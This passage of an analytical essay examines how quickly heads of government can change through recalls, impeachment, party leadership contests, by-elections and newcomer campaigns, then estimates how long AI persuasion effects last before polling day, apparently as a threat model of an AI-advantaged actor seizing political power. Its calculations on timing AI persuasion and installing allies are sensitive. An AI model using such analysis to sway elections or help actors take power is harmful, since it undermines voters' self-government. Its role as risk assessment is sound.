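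They also question the historical evidence. Of the 33 countries that stayed democratic from 1972 to 1994, 22 had parliamentary systems and only six had presidential ones. But parliamentary systems were more common in places where democracy was more likely to last anyway, such as rich countries and former British colonies. They largely agree with Linz about outsiders, but add that outsiders rarely win where parties are well established.

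Later research found that presidential terms are less rigid in practice than in law. In *Rethinking Presidentialism*, Hochstetler (2006) found that civilian opponents tried to force out about 40 per cent of the presidents elected in South America between 1978 and 2003, and that 23 per cent left early. Large street protests were decisive. In *Presidential Impeachment and the New Political Instability in Latin America*, Pérez-Liñán (2007) showed that the region's presidents had begun to lose office without democracy collapsing, and that a loyal bloc of legislators was the best protection against impeachment.

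These findings weaken Linz's claim that a coup is the only way out of a fixed term, but they support his underlying concern because several of the exits involved violent unrest. South Korea supports both points. Yoon faced a hostile Assembly with more than two years left in his term and resorted to martial law, but South Korea then replaced him through an orderly constitutional process.

A presidential term is not guaranteed. A 23 per cent chance of leaving early, spread over a term of four to six years, comes to about 2 or 3 per cent in any six months. This rough figure comes from one region in a turbulent period, and it does not measure the chance that voters then choose the successor.

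### What voters can start by themselves

Voters can start a recall without any politician's agreement only where the law lets them petition against that office. They can petition to recall California's governor, Taiwan's district legislators and Venezuela's president. International IDEA's *Which individuals/positions may be subject to the recall?* shows that a proposal to recall Taiwan's president, by contrast, must first pass through the legislature. In Britain, a petition to recall a member of parliament can open only after the member is convicted of certain crimes or suspended from the House of Commons. US presidents and members of Congress cannot be recalled.

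A petition also takes physical work that persuasion alone cannot replace. In California, each voter must sign in person, and the person collecting the signature must witness it. The Newsom recall needed an average of about 9,300 valid signatures a day for 160 days. An actor with an AI advantage might find willing signers and plan routes faster than its rivals, but it would still need thousands of volunteers or a large payroll. Officials then verify the signatures and set the date, and a hostile authority can use those steps to delay or stop the vote, as happened in Venezuela.

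Voters cannot start an impeachment trial. They can protest and threaten legislators with defeat at the next election, and this pressure seems to have worked in South Korea, where a Gallup Korea poll published the day before the second vote found 75 per cent in favour of impeachment. A president's exposure to removal depends in practice on how many of the president's own allies would have to change sides, which was eight in South Korea. In the US Senate, where conviction takes 67 votes if everyone is present, the 56 Democrats and allied independents elected or still serving after November 2026 would need 11 Republicans. Conviction would make the vice-president president but would not bring the 2028 election forward.

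## Changing the head of government without a general election

Removing a president early usually takes a recall or a trial. A prime minister has no guaranteed term and loses office after losing the support of most legislators or of the majority party. This can happen at any time during a parliament's term and doesn't change the deadline for the next election.

If a British prime minister resigns and the government has a majority, the party or parties in government choose the successor, according to the Institute for Government's *Appointment of prime ministers and the role of the King*. The king then appoints that person. A vote of no confidence can put a different party in office, as Spain's did in 2018.

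In Britain, most changes of prime minister happen outside general elections. Full Fact's *'Unelected' Prime Ministers* (2016), later updated, counted 28 changes between 1900 and August 2019, 17 of them outside general elections. The four changes since then bring the total to 20 out of 32. Prime ministers have therefore changed without an election about once every six years, which implies roughly an 8 per cent chance in any six months. Five of the 20 changes have come since July 2016, so the recent rate is at least twice as high.

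According to *Changing Prime Ministers mid-term and the constitution*, on the constitutional blog emptycity, parties nearly always gain and lose power at general elections, while prime ministers come and go on a separate cycle. Every prime minister since 1974 has either taken office or left it between elections.

### Britain from May to July 2026

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the local elections |
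|---|---|---|
| 7 May | Labour, the governing party, loses nearly 1,500 council seats | 0 |
| 14 May | The member of parliament (MP) for Makerfield gives up the seat so that Andy Burnham can stand | 7 |
| 18 June | Burnham wins the by-election | 42 |
| 22 June | Burnham enters Parliament, and Keir Starmer announces his resignation | 46 |
| 9 July | Nominations for Labour leader open | 63 |
| 17 July | Burnham becomes Labour leader | 71 |
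| 20 July | The king appoints Burnham prime minister | 74 |

Burnham therefore became prime minister 32 days after winning a seat. The general election deadline remained August 2029.

By 14 May, 103 Labour MPs had called on Starmer to resign or set a date for leaving. This was more than the 81 needed to nominate a challenger, but they had not united behind one. Labour MPs have no formal vote of no confidence in their leader, and many of them wanted Andy Burnham, who could not stand because he was mayor of Greater Manchester and not an MP. Starmer resigned only once Burnham had become eligible.

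Johnston (2026), in *Leadership elections*, a House of Commons Library briefing, sets out the rules for filling a vacancy:

1. A candidate must be a Labour MP.
2. One-fifth of Labour MPs must nominate the candidate. With 403 Labour MPs, that meant 81.
3. The candidate then needs nominations from 5 per cent of local parties, or from at least three affiliated organisations that represent 5 per cent of affiliated members. At least two of the three must be trade unions.
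4. If more than one candidate remains, party members and affiliated supporters vote. If only one does, that person becomes leader.

The second rule lets a popular candidate keep everyone else off the ballot. Morningstar's *Burnham on track to be UK PM* reports that 322 MPs backed Burnham on the first day of nominations. That left 81, and a rival would have needed all of them. Burnham finished with 379, and the remaining 24 MPs were too few to nominate anyone else.

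| Stage | Who could take part | Who did |
|---|---|---|
| Makerfield by-election | 77,462 registered voters | About 45,500, of whom 24,927 chose Burnham |
| MPs' nominations | 403 Labour MPs | 379 nominated Burnham |
| Affiliates' nominations | Trade unions and socialist societies | At least three organisations |
| Party ballot | Eligible members and affiliated supporters | Nobody, because there was one candidate |
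| General election | More than 47 million registered voters | Nobody, because there was no election |

The last row is an estimate based on the Electoral Reform Society's *Briefing on Modernising Electoral Registration* (2026), which puts turnout in 2024 at 59.9 per cent and the number who did not vote at around 19 million. Labour had 264,754 members at the end of 2025, according to LabourList's *Labour membership drops by more than a fifth in 2025* (2026). Few members of the affiliated unions had a direct say either. The shopworkers' union Usdaw (2026) has about 370,000 members, but its executive council decided whom to nominate.

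Three left-wing members of Labour's National Executive Committee, which sets the timetable, objected that the party was excluding its own members. Barnard, Bolton and Dar (2026) report in *Emergency NEC* that affiliates had 24 hours to nominate, while local parties had no time to do so before a leader was likely to be chosen unopposed. The committee rejected a proposal to allow two more weeks.

The usual defence of letting MPs choose the prime minister is that the prime minister answers to the House of Commons. A vote of party members in 2026 would also have left out more than 99 per cent of the electorate. Labour's deputy leader won in October 2025 with 87,407 votes, on a turnout of 16.6 per cent, and a similar number of votes could have chosen the prime minister.

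Under the timetable in the Labour Party's *Labour Leadership 2026* (2026), a contested ballot would have produced a result on 29 August, six weeks after Burnham's unopposed victory. Only people who had joined by 25 December 2025 could have voted, so recruiting new members after Starmer resigned could not have swung the result. But the party's executive can change such rules, so they are a weaker safeguard than a constitution.

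### Using a by-election to qualify

A by-election fills a single vacant seat between general elections. Parties have a lot of control over when it happens and who stands. PoliticsHome reports that polling day usually comes four to eight weeks after an MP announces they are leaving, and that the whips of the party that held the seat normally control the timing. The Makerfield by-election took exactly five weeks.

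Burnham also needed his party's permission to stand. In January 2026 Labour's executive, a committee of a few dozen people, refused to let him stand for a different vacant seat, as Mishcon de Reya's *Understanding the Labour Party's governance* (2026) explains. It gave him permission in May, after the local elections. The committee had as much influence over his entry to Parliament as the voters did.

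Voters could still have stopped Burnham. Reform UK had won all eight council wards in Makerfield on 7 May, with about half the vote. Burnham beat its candidate by 9,231 votes, so he would have lost if 4,616 of his supporters had switched to Reform. In the previous by-election held to bring a particular politician into Parliament, at Leyton in 1965, the foreign secretary, Patrick Gordon Walker, lost what had been a safe Labour seat by 205 votes and had to resign.

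Labour's rule is stricter than the constitution, since no law forbids a prime minister from spending a short time outside Parliament. The Institute for Government thinks a prime minister could not stay outside indefinitely. Alec Douglas-Home became prime minister in 1963 while still in the House of Lords, then gave up his peerage and won a by-election. In some other countries and parties, someone without a seat can take office first and find one later.

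### Spain's vote of no confidence in 2018

Spain replaced its prime minister and its governing party in about a week. On 24 May 2018 a court found several people linked to the governing Popular Party guilty of corruption and ruled that the party had profited from it. The next day the Socialists proposed a constructive vote of no confidence in Mariano Rajoy, naming their leader, Pedro Sánchez, as his replacement. Parliament passed it on 1 June, and Sánchez took office on 2 June.

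Spain's constitution sets most of the timetable for replacing a prime minister through a no-confidence motion. One-tenth of the lower house can propose the motion, and members must wait at least five days before voting on it. It needs an absolute majority, 176 of the 350 members, to pass. The prime minister cannot dissolve parliament while the motion is pending.

The Socialists held 84 seats, but the motion got 180 votes. Five came from the Basque Nationalist Party, which had supported Rajoy's budget the week before. Without them, the motion would have had 175 votes and failed. Sánchez was not a member of parliament, having given up his seat in 2016, but Spanish law did not require a prime minister to be one.

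Such votes rarely succeed. Spain's three earlier ones, in 1980, 1987 and 2017, all failed, because parties that want a prime minister gone often can't agree on a replacement. Requiring a constructive vote therefore protects a minority government mainly while the opposition is divided.

### Canada's change of leader in 2025

In 2025, a person who had never held elected office became prime minister of Canada by winning a party contest. Justin Trudeau announced on 6 January that he would resign once the Liberal Party had chosen a new leader. He had Parliament prorogued until 24 March, after the contest, so the opposition parties could not carry out their promise to vote the government down before then.

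Mark Carney, a former governor of the Bank of Canada and the Bank of England, joined the race on 16 January. About 152,000 registered Liberals voted, and Carney won 86 per cent of their votes on 9 March. He became prime minister on 14 March, 57 days after entering the race, although he had no seat in Parliament.

People could register as Liberals for free until three weeks after Trudeau's announcement, which made the contest much more open to new recruits than Labour's. The party still controlled who could run, charging candidates C$350,000 and barring two people who wanted to stand.

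On 23 March, the day before Parliament was due to return, Carney called a general election for 28 April. Canadians therefore voted 45 days after he took office. The Liberals, who had been more than 20 points behind in some January polls, won 169 of the 343 seats, three short of a majority. Carney was only partly responsible for the recovery, because threats from the US president, Donald Trump, to impose tariffs and annex Canada had also changed the campaign.

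British prime ministers who take over between general elections seldom call one soon afterwards. Full Fact found that only three of the 17 who took over this way before August 2019 called an election within 50 days.

### How the number of people choosing affects the wait

These changes of leader took between 5 and 67 days, counting from the resignation announcement or, in Spain, from the day the Socialists filed their motion.

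| Change | Start | New leader takes office | Days | Who made the final choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, Truss to Sunak | 20 October 2022 | 25 October 2022 | 5 | Conservative MPs |
| Spain, Rajoy to Sánchez | 25 May 2018 | 2 June 2018 | 8 | 180 members of parliament |
| Britain, Starmer to Burnham | 22 June 2026 | 20 July 2026 | 28 | 379 Labour MPs and at least three affiliates |
| Britain, Johnson to Truss | 7 July 2022 | 6 September 2022 | 61 | About 142,000 Conservative members |
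| Canada, Trudeau to Carney | 6 January 2025 | 14 March 2025 | 67 | About 152,000 registered Liberals |

The two Conservative contests were held in the same year. The first took two months because party members voted. In the second, candidates needed nominations from 100 MPs, only Rishi Sunak was nominated, and the contest ended in five days. A party in a crisis has a strong reason to avoid a members' vote, so an assessor should base the minimum wait on the five-day contest.

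Party members can also stop a change that legislators want. In 2016 Labour MPs voted by 172 to 40 that they had no confidence in their leader, Jeremy Corbyn. According to the Institute for Government's *How do Labour Party leadership contests work?*, Corbyn refused to resign, arguing that his support among members mattered more. The members then re-elected him. Labour was in opposition at the time. A prime minister would find it much harder to carry on after such a vote, since the same MPs could bring down the government.

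### What the new leader inherits

A leader who takes over mid-term inherits the existing parliament. Burnham could pass laws from the first day because Labour already had a large majority, but voters had elected those MPs on Starmer's programme. The Institute for Government's *Mid-term prime ministers* points out that such leaders have less time and take over policies already under way. By convention, the House of Lords lets through what a governing party promised at the last election, but it has more freedom to delay new proposals, usually for about a year.

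Sánchez was in a much worse position because his party held fewer than a quarter of the seats in the lower house, and the party he had removed from government still controlled the upper one. The lower house rejected his budget in February 2019, and Spain held a general election that April, less than 11 months after he took office.

A governing party that can replace a prime minister without a general election can also remove the replacement. Liz Truss lasted 49 days. Keir Starmer won a landslide in 2024 and was out of office two years later, and 81 Labour MPs could now nominate a challenger to his successor, Andy Burnham. An AI-advantaged actor that got an ally into office this way would also have to keep the ally's colleagues content, or the ally could lose the post just as quickly.

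Most people who become head of government through a party have spent decades in it. Burnham first entered Parliament in 2001, served in two prime ministers' cabinets and lost two earlier leadership contests (ABC7 San Francisco, *Andy Burnham becomes UK's next prime minister after meeting with King Charles*, 2026). Yet Lawless, in *Andy Burnham is declared leader of UK's Labour Party* (2026), describes him as largely unknown to voters outside Manchester. He needed a reputation among colleagues instead. Carney is the exception, but he had run two central banks and advised the Liberals on the economy. A true newcomer would probably have to wait many years, but someone who backs an established politician may have to wait only until the next crisis.

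### Whom the calendar restrains

Election dates limit voters far more than they limit the few hundred people who can change a leader. As of 6 December 2026, Britain's roughly 47 million voters are not guaranteed a say until 2029, and an early election called the next day would still take six weeks. If Burnham resigned, Labour MPs could agree on a successor within a week. An assessment of a parliamentary country should therefore give two minimum waits, one for a new leader whom voters choose and one for a new leader whom legislators or party members choose.

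Better persuasion would not necessarily produce a new prime minister in days, even though the wait is shorter. Legislators know the candidates personally and have their own careers to protect, so an advantage in mass messaging may not carry over to a few hundred of them. Public opinion influences them mainly by making them fear losing their seats. That fear became much more pressing after the local elections of May 2026, which filled no seats in the House of Commons but began a 74-day process that ended with a new prime minister. The next English local elections, due on 6 May 2027, therefore belong in an assessor's calendar too.

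## Whether support can be won in time and kept until polling day

A few hundred legislators can replace a prime minister in days, but a person or group that needs voters' support must win it before polling day and keep it until then. An early election leaves little time to do this. When the term is long and fixed, those who win support early can lose it before the vote.

### How fast newcomers have won

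Silvio Berlusconi, Emmanuel Macron and Volodymyr Zelensky each won national office within 14 months of launching a party or campaign, because an election was already due. Péter Magyar of Hungary gained support about as quickly but had to wait more than two years for a general election.

| Newcomer | Launch | Deciding vote | Takes office | Days from launch to vote | Days from launch to office |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
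| Berlusconi, Forza Italia | 26 January 1994 | 27–28 March 1994 | 10 May 1994 | 61 | 104 |
| Macron, En Marche | 6 April 2016 | 7 May 2017 | 14 May 2017 | 396 | 403 |
| Zelensky, Servant of the People | 31 December 2018 | 21 April 2019 | 20 May 2019 | 111 | 140 |
| Magyar, Tisza | 15 March 2024 | 12 April 2026 | 9 May 2026 | 758 | 785 |

Berlusconi entered Italian politics ten days after the president dissolved parliament, and Forza Italia won more votes than any other party two months later. Zelensky, a comedian, declared his candidacy on television on New Year's Eve and won 73 per cent of the run-off vote in April. Macron took longer, but the election was scheduled, and he launched his movement more than a year before it.

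These intervals partly reflect when each man chose to start, so they don't show the minimum time a newcomer needs. They also leave out years of preparation. Berlusconi owned three national television channels, and his staff had been building a network of supporters' clubs since 1993. Macron had been economy minister for two years. Zelensky had played a president in a popular television series since 2015.

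Their opponents were also weak. Corruption investigations had destroyed Italy's old governing parties, and the early favourite in France, François Fillon, came under criminal investigation during the campaign. An AI-advantaged actor that backed an unknown candidate against a strong government would have neither benefit. Still, Călin Georgescu rose within about a month from single figures in the polls to first place in the opening round of Romania's 2024 presidential election. A court then annulled the vote.

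Winning control of parliament took a little longer. Macron's party won a majority five weeks after he took office. Zelensky dissolved parliament, and his party won a majority two months after his inauguration. Berlusconi governed with partners who distrusted each other, and he resigned after seven months when one of them withdrew.

### Hungary's two-year wait

Magyar was an insider in Fidesz, the party of Prime Minister Viktor Orbán, until a scandal over a presidential pardon in February 2024. On 15 March he told a rally in Budapest that he would found a party. He had too little time to register one before June's European Parliament election, so he joined Tisza, a tiny existing party. It won 30 per cent of the vote, 86 days after the rally.

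Tisza was ahead in the polls by autumn 2024. Reuters' *Hungary's opposition Tisza overtakes ruling Fidesz among decided voters in fresh poll* (2024) reported its lead on 23 October. OSW, a research institute in Warsaw, describes Tisza as the first party in 18 years to overtake Fidesz. By December, one poll showed it more than ten points ahead, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Hungarian Politics Has a New Star and It's Not Viktor Orban* (2024).

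On 1 January 2025, Magyar demanded an early election, according to The Kyiv Independent's *Citing Orban's 'corruption,' Hungarian opposition leader calls for early elections*. A vote that winter might have made him prime minister within a year of his first rally. The government replied that Hungarians would vote in 2026, ArcaMax reported. Fidesz and its ally held two-thirds of parliament, so the opposition could not force an earlier vote. The president called the election on 13 January 2026, 89 days before the vote, according to PACE's *Observation of the parliamentary elections in Hungary* (2026).

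Tisza kept the lead it had held since autumn 2024 in polls by the company Medián, which in January 2026 put it at 51 per cent to Fidesz's 39 among people who intended to vote, according to OSW. On 12 April, 536 days after the poll that Reuters reported, Tisza won by 53.2 per cent to 38.6. Political Capital's *Hungarian Citizen Election Report* (2026) gives it 141 of the 199 seats. Hungary has a single chamber, and two-thirds of its members can change the constitution, so Tisza won office and the power to change the constitution at the same time. By July it had amended the constitution to limit prime ministers to eight years.

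The election calendar delayed Magyar by about 17 months but did not change who won. The government used the extra time to redraw constituencies in December 2024, which opposition parties said was meant to weaken them. The ruling party also amplified many of the leaks and personal attacks Magyar faced, but OSW found in 2025 that these had not reduced his support. In ODIHR's *Hungary's parliamentary elections* (2026), election observers reported record turnout and a genuine choice, but also systemic advantages for the ruling party.

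### Newcomers whose support did not last

Berlusconi, Macron, Zelensky and Magyar all won, but their wins alone don't show how often fast-rising newcomers succeed. Others led the polls or won a nationwide vote, then lost support before the election that could have put them in power.

| Newcomer | High point | Election | Months between | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SDP–Liberal Alliance, Britain | About 50% in a poll, December 1981 | June 1983 | 18 | 25% of the vote, 23 of 650 seats |
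| Ross Perot, United States | 39% in a poll, June 1992 | November 1992 | 5 | 19% of the vote, no electors |
| Podemos, Spain | 28% in a poll, November 2014 | December 2015 | 13 | 21% of the vote, third place |
| Brexit Party, Britain | Over 30% in the European Parliament election, May 2019 | December 2019 | 7 | 2% of the vote, no seats |

After taking the lead, the Alliance waited about as long for an election as Tisza did, and lost half its support. In the meantime, victory in the Falklands War had revived the Conservative government. Perot, a businessman, dropped out of the race in July and came back in October. Podemos shared discontented voters with Ciudadanos, another party new to national politics. The Brexit Party lost its purpose when the Conservatives chose a leader who promised to deliver Brexit, and it did not contest the seats they held.

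A longer wait leaves more time for wars, blunders and imitators to reduce a newcomer's support. But these four cases were hand-picked, as were the winners. A fair success rate would have to include every newcomer who reached, say, 20 per cent in the polls, and most new parties never do.

### AI against expert persuaders

Most of these campaigns came before modern chatbots, so they can't show whether AI would win voters faster or hold them longer. Experiments have clearly measured the immediate effect of a conversation. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 online participants. In the first three, participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. The researchers randomly assigned them to an AI or a human persuader, without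 telling them which, and compared them with people who had chatted about something unrelated to politics.

| Persuader | Who they were | Average shift in points |
|---|---|---|
| Members of the public | 132 online workers | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 people from a British fundraising firm | 6.9 |
| Tournament winners | The best 87 of 1,154 contestants | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 56 people, including four world champions | 8.3 |
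| The same debaters after coaching | 43 people who had practised against the AI | 9.7 |
| AI | Leading models from four companies | 13 to 14 |

The humans competed for cash prizes, and the debaters chose the topics, but none of them reliably beat the AI's average. Its advantage seems to come from volume, since it wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it did only as well as the coached debaters.

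AI also does better than campaign advertising. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven models on 19,145 people. On one immigration policy, chatting with an AI raised support by about 20 percentage points, while a short video of a human advocate raised it by 13.5. But they measured opinions immediately afterwards, so the results don't show how much of that support would last until an election.

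### What remains months later

In September 2026, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues contacted their participants again. In the policy experiments, 2,782 people rated the same proposals a median of ten months after their conversations. Among them, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

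Its effect on behaviour seems to have faded as well. In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to a charity. Those who had talked to the AI gave 21 pence more than the comparison group, and those who had talked to canvassers gave 7 pence more. About four and a half months later, the researchers offered them another £1 and detected no effect from either kind of conversation.

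They had not registered the plan for the follow-up in advance, and some people did not return. However, two of three earlier studies also found substantial fading:

- Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, ran experiments with 76,977 people in Britain. In the one with a follow-up, 36 to 42 per cent of the effect remained after a month.
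- Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, tested chatbots that promoted candidates before the 2024 US election. About a third of the change in people's preferences remained just over a month later, or a quarter if everyone who didn't return had gone back to their old view.
- Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, found almost no fading after two months. Their chatbot argued people out of conspiracy theories, though, and giving up a false belief may be more permanent than warming to a policy.

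The American result is less certain than the one-third figure suggests. That figure measures how far each person's initial change persisted. When Lin and colleagues directly compared people who had talked to the two candidates' chatbots, the remaining difference in candidate preference was too small to distinguish from chance.

In *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary on these experiments, Vargiu and Nai (2025) argue that the third of the shift that lasted answers critics who expected the shifts to be volatile and inconsequential. That is fair for an election a month away, but the critics have a stronger case, based on the ten-month results, when the next vote is a year or more away.

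### How fast support might decay

The simplest assumption is exponential decay, in which the effect halves over every period of the same length. If H is that half-life in months:

share left after t months = 2^(−t/H)

The effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 in ten months, which gives a half-life of H = 10 × ln 2 / ln(12.9/1.9), or about 3.6 months. This estimate is rough, because the 95 per cent confidence interval for the later effect runs from 0.4 to 3.3 points, which puts the half-life between about two and five months.

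If the effect has a half-life of 3.6 months, 83 per cent of it should remain after one month. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues found that about half that much did. The effect may therefore fade quickly in the first weeks and slowly afterwards, perhaps because people soon forget most of the arguments but remember a few for a long time.

A curve that passes through both results, 39 per cent after one month and about 15 per cent after ten, is:

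share left after t months = 0.39 × t^(−0.42)

It is only an illustration, because it combines two studies that used different models and topics, and it doesn't work for the first few days. It still shows how much depends on the shape of the decay.

| Time from conversation to vote | Left with a constant half-life | Left with a fast drop, then slow decay |
|---|---|---|
| 16 days, as in Japan's 2026 early election | 90% | 51% |
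| 45 days, about as long as Serbia's 2026 campaign | 75% | 33% |
| 6 months | 32% | 18% |
| 12 months | 10% | 14% |
| 23 months, from 6 December 2026 to the next US presidential election | 1% | 10% |

An initial 12.9 points would shrink to between 4 and 10 after 45 days, and to at most about 1.3 after 23 months. The two curves differ most for short campaigns, but even 4 points could decide a close race.

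More persuasive AI models would not let a campaign win support much earlier and keep it until polling day. If the effect of persuasion fades with a constant half-life of 3.6 months, an AI twice as persuasive could speak to voters only 3.6 months earlier and have the same effect on polling day. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues found that a tenfold increase in the computing power used to train a model was associated with only 1.6 percentage points more persuasion, although extra training aimed at persuasion could add more. An actor with a much better AI would probably gain more by reaching voters close to the election than by starting early.

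### Why policy attitudes are not votes

People may have weakly held opinions about a policy they seldom think about, but many have supported the same party for years. A shift in opinion also may not change a vote. Someone whose support for a proposal rises from 20 to 30 out of 100 still opposes it.

Lin and colleagues therefore also asked people how they would vote if the election were that day. In the United States, chatting with an AI that promoted Kamala Harris raised the share who would vote for her by 2.1 percentage points, and chatting with one that promoted Donald Trump raised his share by 1.4. In Canada, before the 2025 election, the gains were 5.0 points for Mark Carney and 7.2 for Pierre Poilievre, although Poilievre's gain was only 2.5 when the AI avoided facts and evidence. In Poland, people who had talked to an AI promoting one presidential candidate were 6 to 9 points more likely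 to choose that candidate than people who had talked to one promoting the rival.

Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* suggests that AI could matter most where voters haven't made up their minds. That may be why the effects were smaller in the United States, where most people already had firm views of Trump.

These figures apply only to people who had the conversation. The effect on the national result is roughly:

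change in vote share = share of voters reached × effect on those voters × share of the effect left on polling day

Suppose an AI reaches one voter in five and raises a candidate's support among them by 5 points, the increase in Carney's case. The candidate's national share immediately rises by 1 point. If this effect faded like effects on policy attitudes, between 0.3 and 0.75 of a point would remain after 45 days, and no more than 0.1 after 23 months. Effects on vote intentions may last longer. In the American follow-up, the pro-Harris AI still had a detectable effect on stated support for Harris, but the pro-Trump AI had no detectable effect on support for Trump.

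Reaching one voter in five would be hard. The researchers in these experiments paid participants to talk, and the participants knew the AI would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025). Most people who receive an unexpected political message don't stay for a 14-minute discussion.

Changing someone's opinion is also different from getting them to act. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had AI models ask 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions and donate to the organisations behind them. Signing rose by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. But the versions of the AI that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. The correlation between opinion change and signing was 0.05 across 15 conditions in the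 first experiment and 0.18 across eight strategies in the second, neither distinguishable from zero.

Opinions changed mostly among people who had not supported the cause, whereas signing rose mostly among those who already did. Similarly, in the American voter experiment, each candidate's AI made that candidate's own supporters about 2 points more likely to say they would vote.

An AI-advantaged actor could therefore gain votes without changing anyone's mind, by getting sympathetic people to the polls. The effect would need to last only until they voted, so evidence that opinions fade slowly is a poor guide to it. The actor would still have to wait for an election and would need enough supporters to begin with. Signing a petition also takes less effort than voting, and none of these experiments measured whether people voted.

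### Whether a campaign can keep its support

All the decay figures come from short, one-off persuasion attempts, but a real campaign would contact people again. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues leave open whether repeated conversations would sustain or increase the effect.

If each new conversation merely restores the original 12.9 points, only the last one before polling day matters. If each adds another 12.9 points to whatever remains, monthly conversations would eventually raise the effect to about 21 points if 39 per cent of it survives each month, and to about 74 if 83 per cent does. The last figure is hardly believable, since most people would reach the end of the scale first and a repeated argument usually loses force. Nobody has yet measured where the effect of repeated conversations falls between 13 and 74 points.

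Repeated contact is also much easier for a company whose chatbot people already consult every week than for a campaign that has to persuade people to reply each time. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues warn that AI suppliers could influence contests by deciding which positions their models will argue for. The long wait before an election might be an opportunity for such a company.

Support may also last if people become loyal to a party. By January 2025 Tisza had about 200 local groups with more than 20,000 members, and that spring over a million people answered its policy questionnaire. Someone who has joined a group or defended a party in front of friends has reasons to stay with it even after forgetting the argument that first persuaded them. An AI could help recruit such people, but the experiments did not test whether chatting with an AI makes people this committed.

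A visible lead can attract further support. Magyar told BNN Bloomberg in December 2024 that more people were starting to believe they could defeat the ruling elite. Tisza's lead also helped to remove its competitors. Over the next 14 months at least half a dozen small opposition parties decided not to stand, several to avoid splitting the vote. The Socialists, who had governed Hungary twice, called for unity behind the strongest challenger. In Britain, the Alliance had an even more striking lead in 1981 but could not hold it.

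A long campaign also gives opponents time to answer. In the policy experiments, participants heard only the AI's side. In an election, rivals would see the polls move and could use AI to argue back. Two years is long enough for them to obtain a model as good as the one first used against them. Journalists could trace who was paying for the messages. Labelling messages as AI-written may not help much by itself, since earlier research cited by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues found that such labels did not make messages less persuasive.

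False claims are a greater liability over a long campaign. Study participants could hardly tell when their partner had told them something untrue, and inaccurate claims were associated with about as much persuasion as accurate ones. In a campaign that lasts days, someone who makes false claims might never have to answer for them. Over many months, fact-checkers and opponents can check claims that voters don't, and a candidate may have to defend the same false claim repeatedly.

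Events probably did more than messages to keep Tisza ahead. OSW links Magyar's rise to scandals within Fidesz and to Hungary's economic troubles. Voters saw those troubles every week in high prices. Support based on this kind of grievance can survive a long wait without much further persuasion. An assessor who sees a newcomer surge should find out what voters are angry about and whether they are likely to still be angry about it on polling day.

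## Postponing, extending or annulling elections

The waits calculated so far assume that the election is held on the published date and that the result stands. But governments and parliaments sometimes postpone a vote or extend their own terms, and courts sometimes annul a result. To judge whether an election calendar is reliable, an assessor needs to know who can change it, what majority they need, and who governs if polling day passes without a vote.

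### Who can move the date

| Election | Who can delay it | What they need | If no vote takes place |
|---|---|---|---|
| US president | Congress can move polling day but not the end of the term | A law | The president's term ends anyway |
| British House of Commons | Parliament | A law that both houses accept | MPs lose their seats after five years, but ministers stay until someone replaces them |
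| Canadian House of Commons | Parliament, in war or insurrection | No more than a third of members opposed | Members stay for the length of the extension |
| German Bundestag | Parliament, by declaring a state of defence | Two-thirds of the votes cast, and the upper house's consent | Members stay until six months after the state of defence ends |
| Ukrainian president and parliament | The president and parliament, through martial law | More than half of parliament | Both stay until voters elect successors |

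Canada's rule lets 115 of the 343 members of the House of Commons block an extension, so a government with a narrow majority can't extend parliament's term by itself. Germany's rule ties the delay to a specific event and limits how long it can last afterwards. Where an ordinary majority can move the election, the published date is reliable only while that majority is willing to keep it.

### Terms that end automatically

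Under the Twentieth Amendment, a US president's term ends at noon on 20 January whether or not anyone has won an election. Postponing the vote therefore wouldn't keep the president in office.

If nobody voted in November 2028, every seat in the House of Representatives would fall vacant on 3 January 2029, leaving no speaker to become acting president. Next in line is the president pro tempore, whom the Senate chooses from its own members. The terms of the Class 3 senators would also have expired, leaving 66 senators. The elections of November 2026 gave the Democrats and allied independents 56 Senate seats, 16 of them in Class 3, so on those numbers they would keep 40 of the 66 and could choose the president pro tempore. If a Republican president stopped the election, a Democrat would therefore probably become acting president.

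When an election is postponed, most countries keep the incumbent in office until a successor takes over. This avoids leaving the country without a leader during a disaster, when it may badly need a government that people recognise. An acting president chosen by two-thirds of a Senate would have a weak claim to lead a country at war. But incumbents also benefit from delay under this rule, so it needs strict limits on who can order one.

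### How British parliaments have lengthened their own terms

In 1716 the British Parliament passed the Septennial Act, which extended the maximum length of a parliament from three years to seven. The act also applied to the parliament that passed it, which had first met in March 1715 and would otherwise have faced voters by 1718. The next general election did not take place until 1722.

The Whig majority had serious reasons for the Act. A rebellion in support of the exiled Stuart dynasty had just collapsed, and the Act's supporters feared another, along with a foreign invasion. They also complained that elections every three years were expensive and kept the country constantly quarrelling. But the Whigs stood to lose an early election, and they could have lengthened future parliaments without lengthening their own. Peers who opposed the bill argued that members who sat past their term would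 owe their seats to Parliament rather than the voters. Federalist 53, another essay usually attributed to Madison, cites the Act as a reason to put terms of office in a constitution that legislators cannot change alone.

The Parliament Act of 1911 cut the maximum to five years. Parliament then extended its own life in both world wars:

- In the First World War, a parliament due to end in January 1916 lasted until the election of December 1918.
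- In the Second, annual laws from 1940 to 1944 prolonged a parliament elected in 1935. Britain voted again in July 1945, almost ten years after the previous general election.

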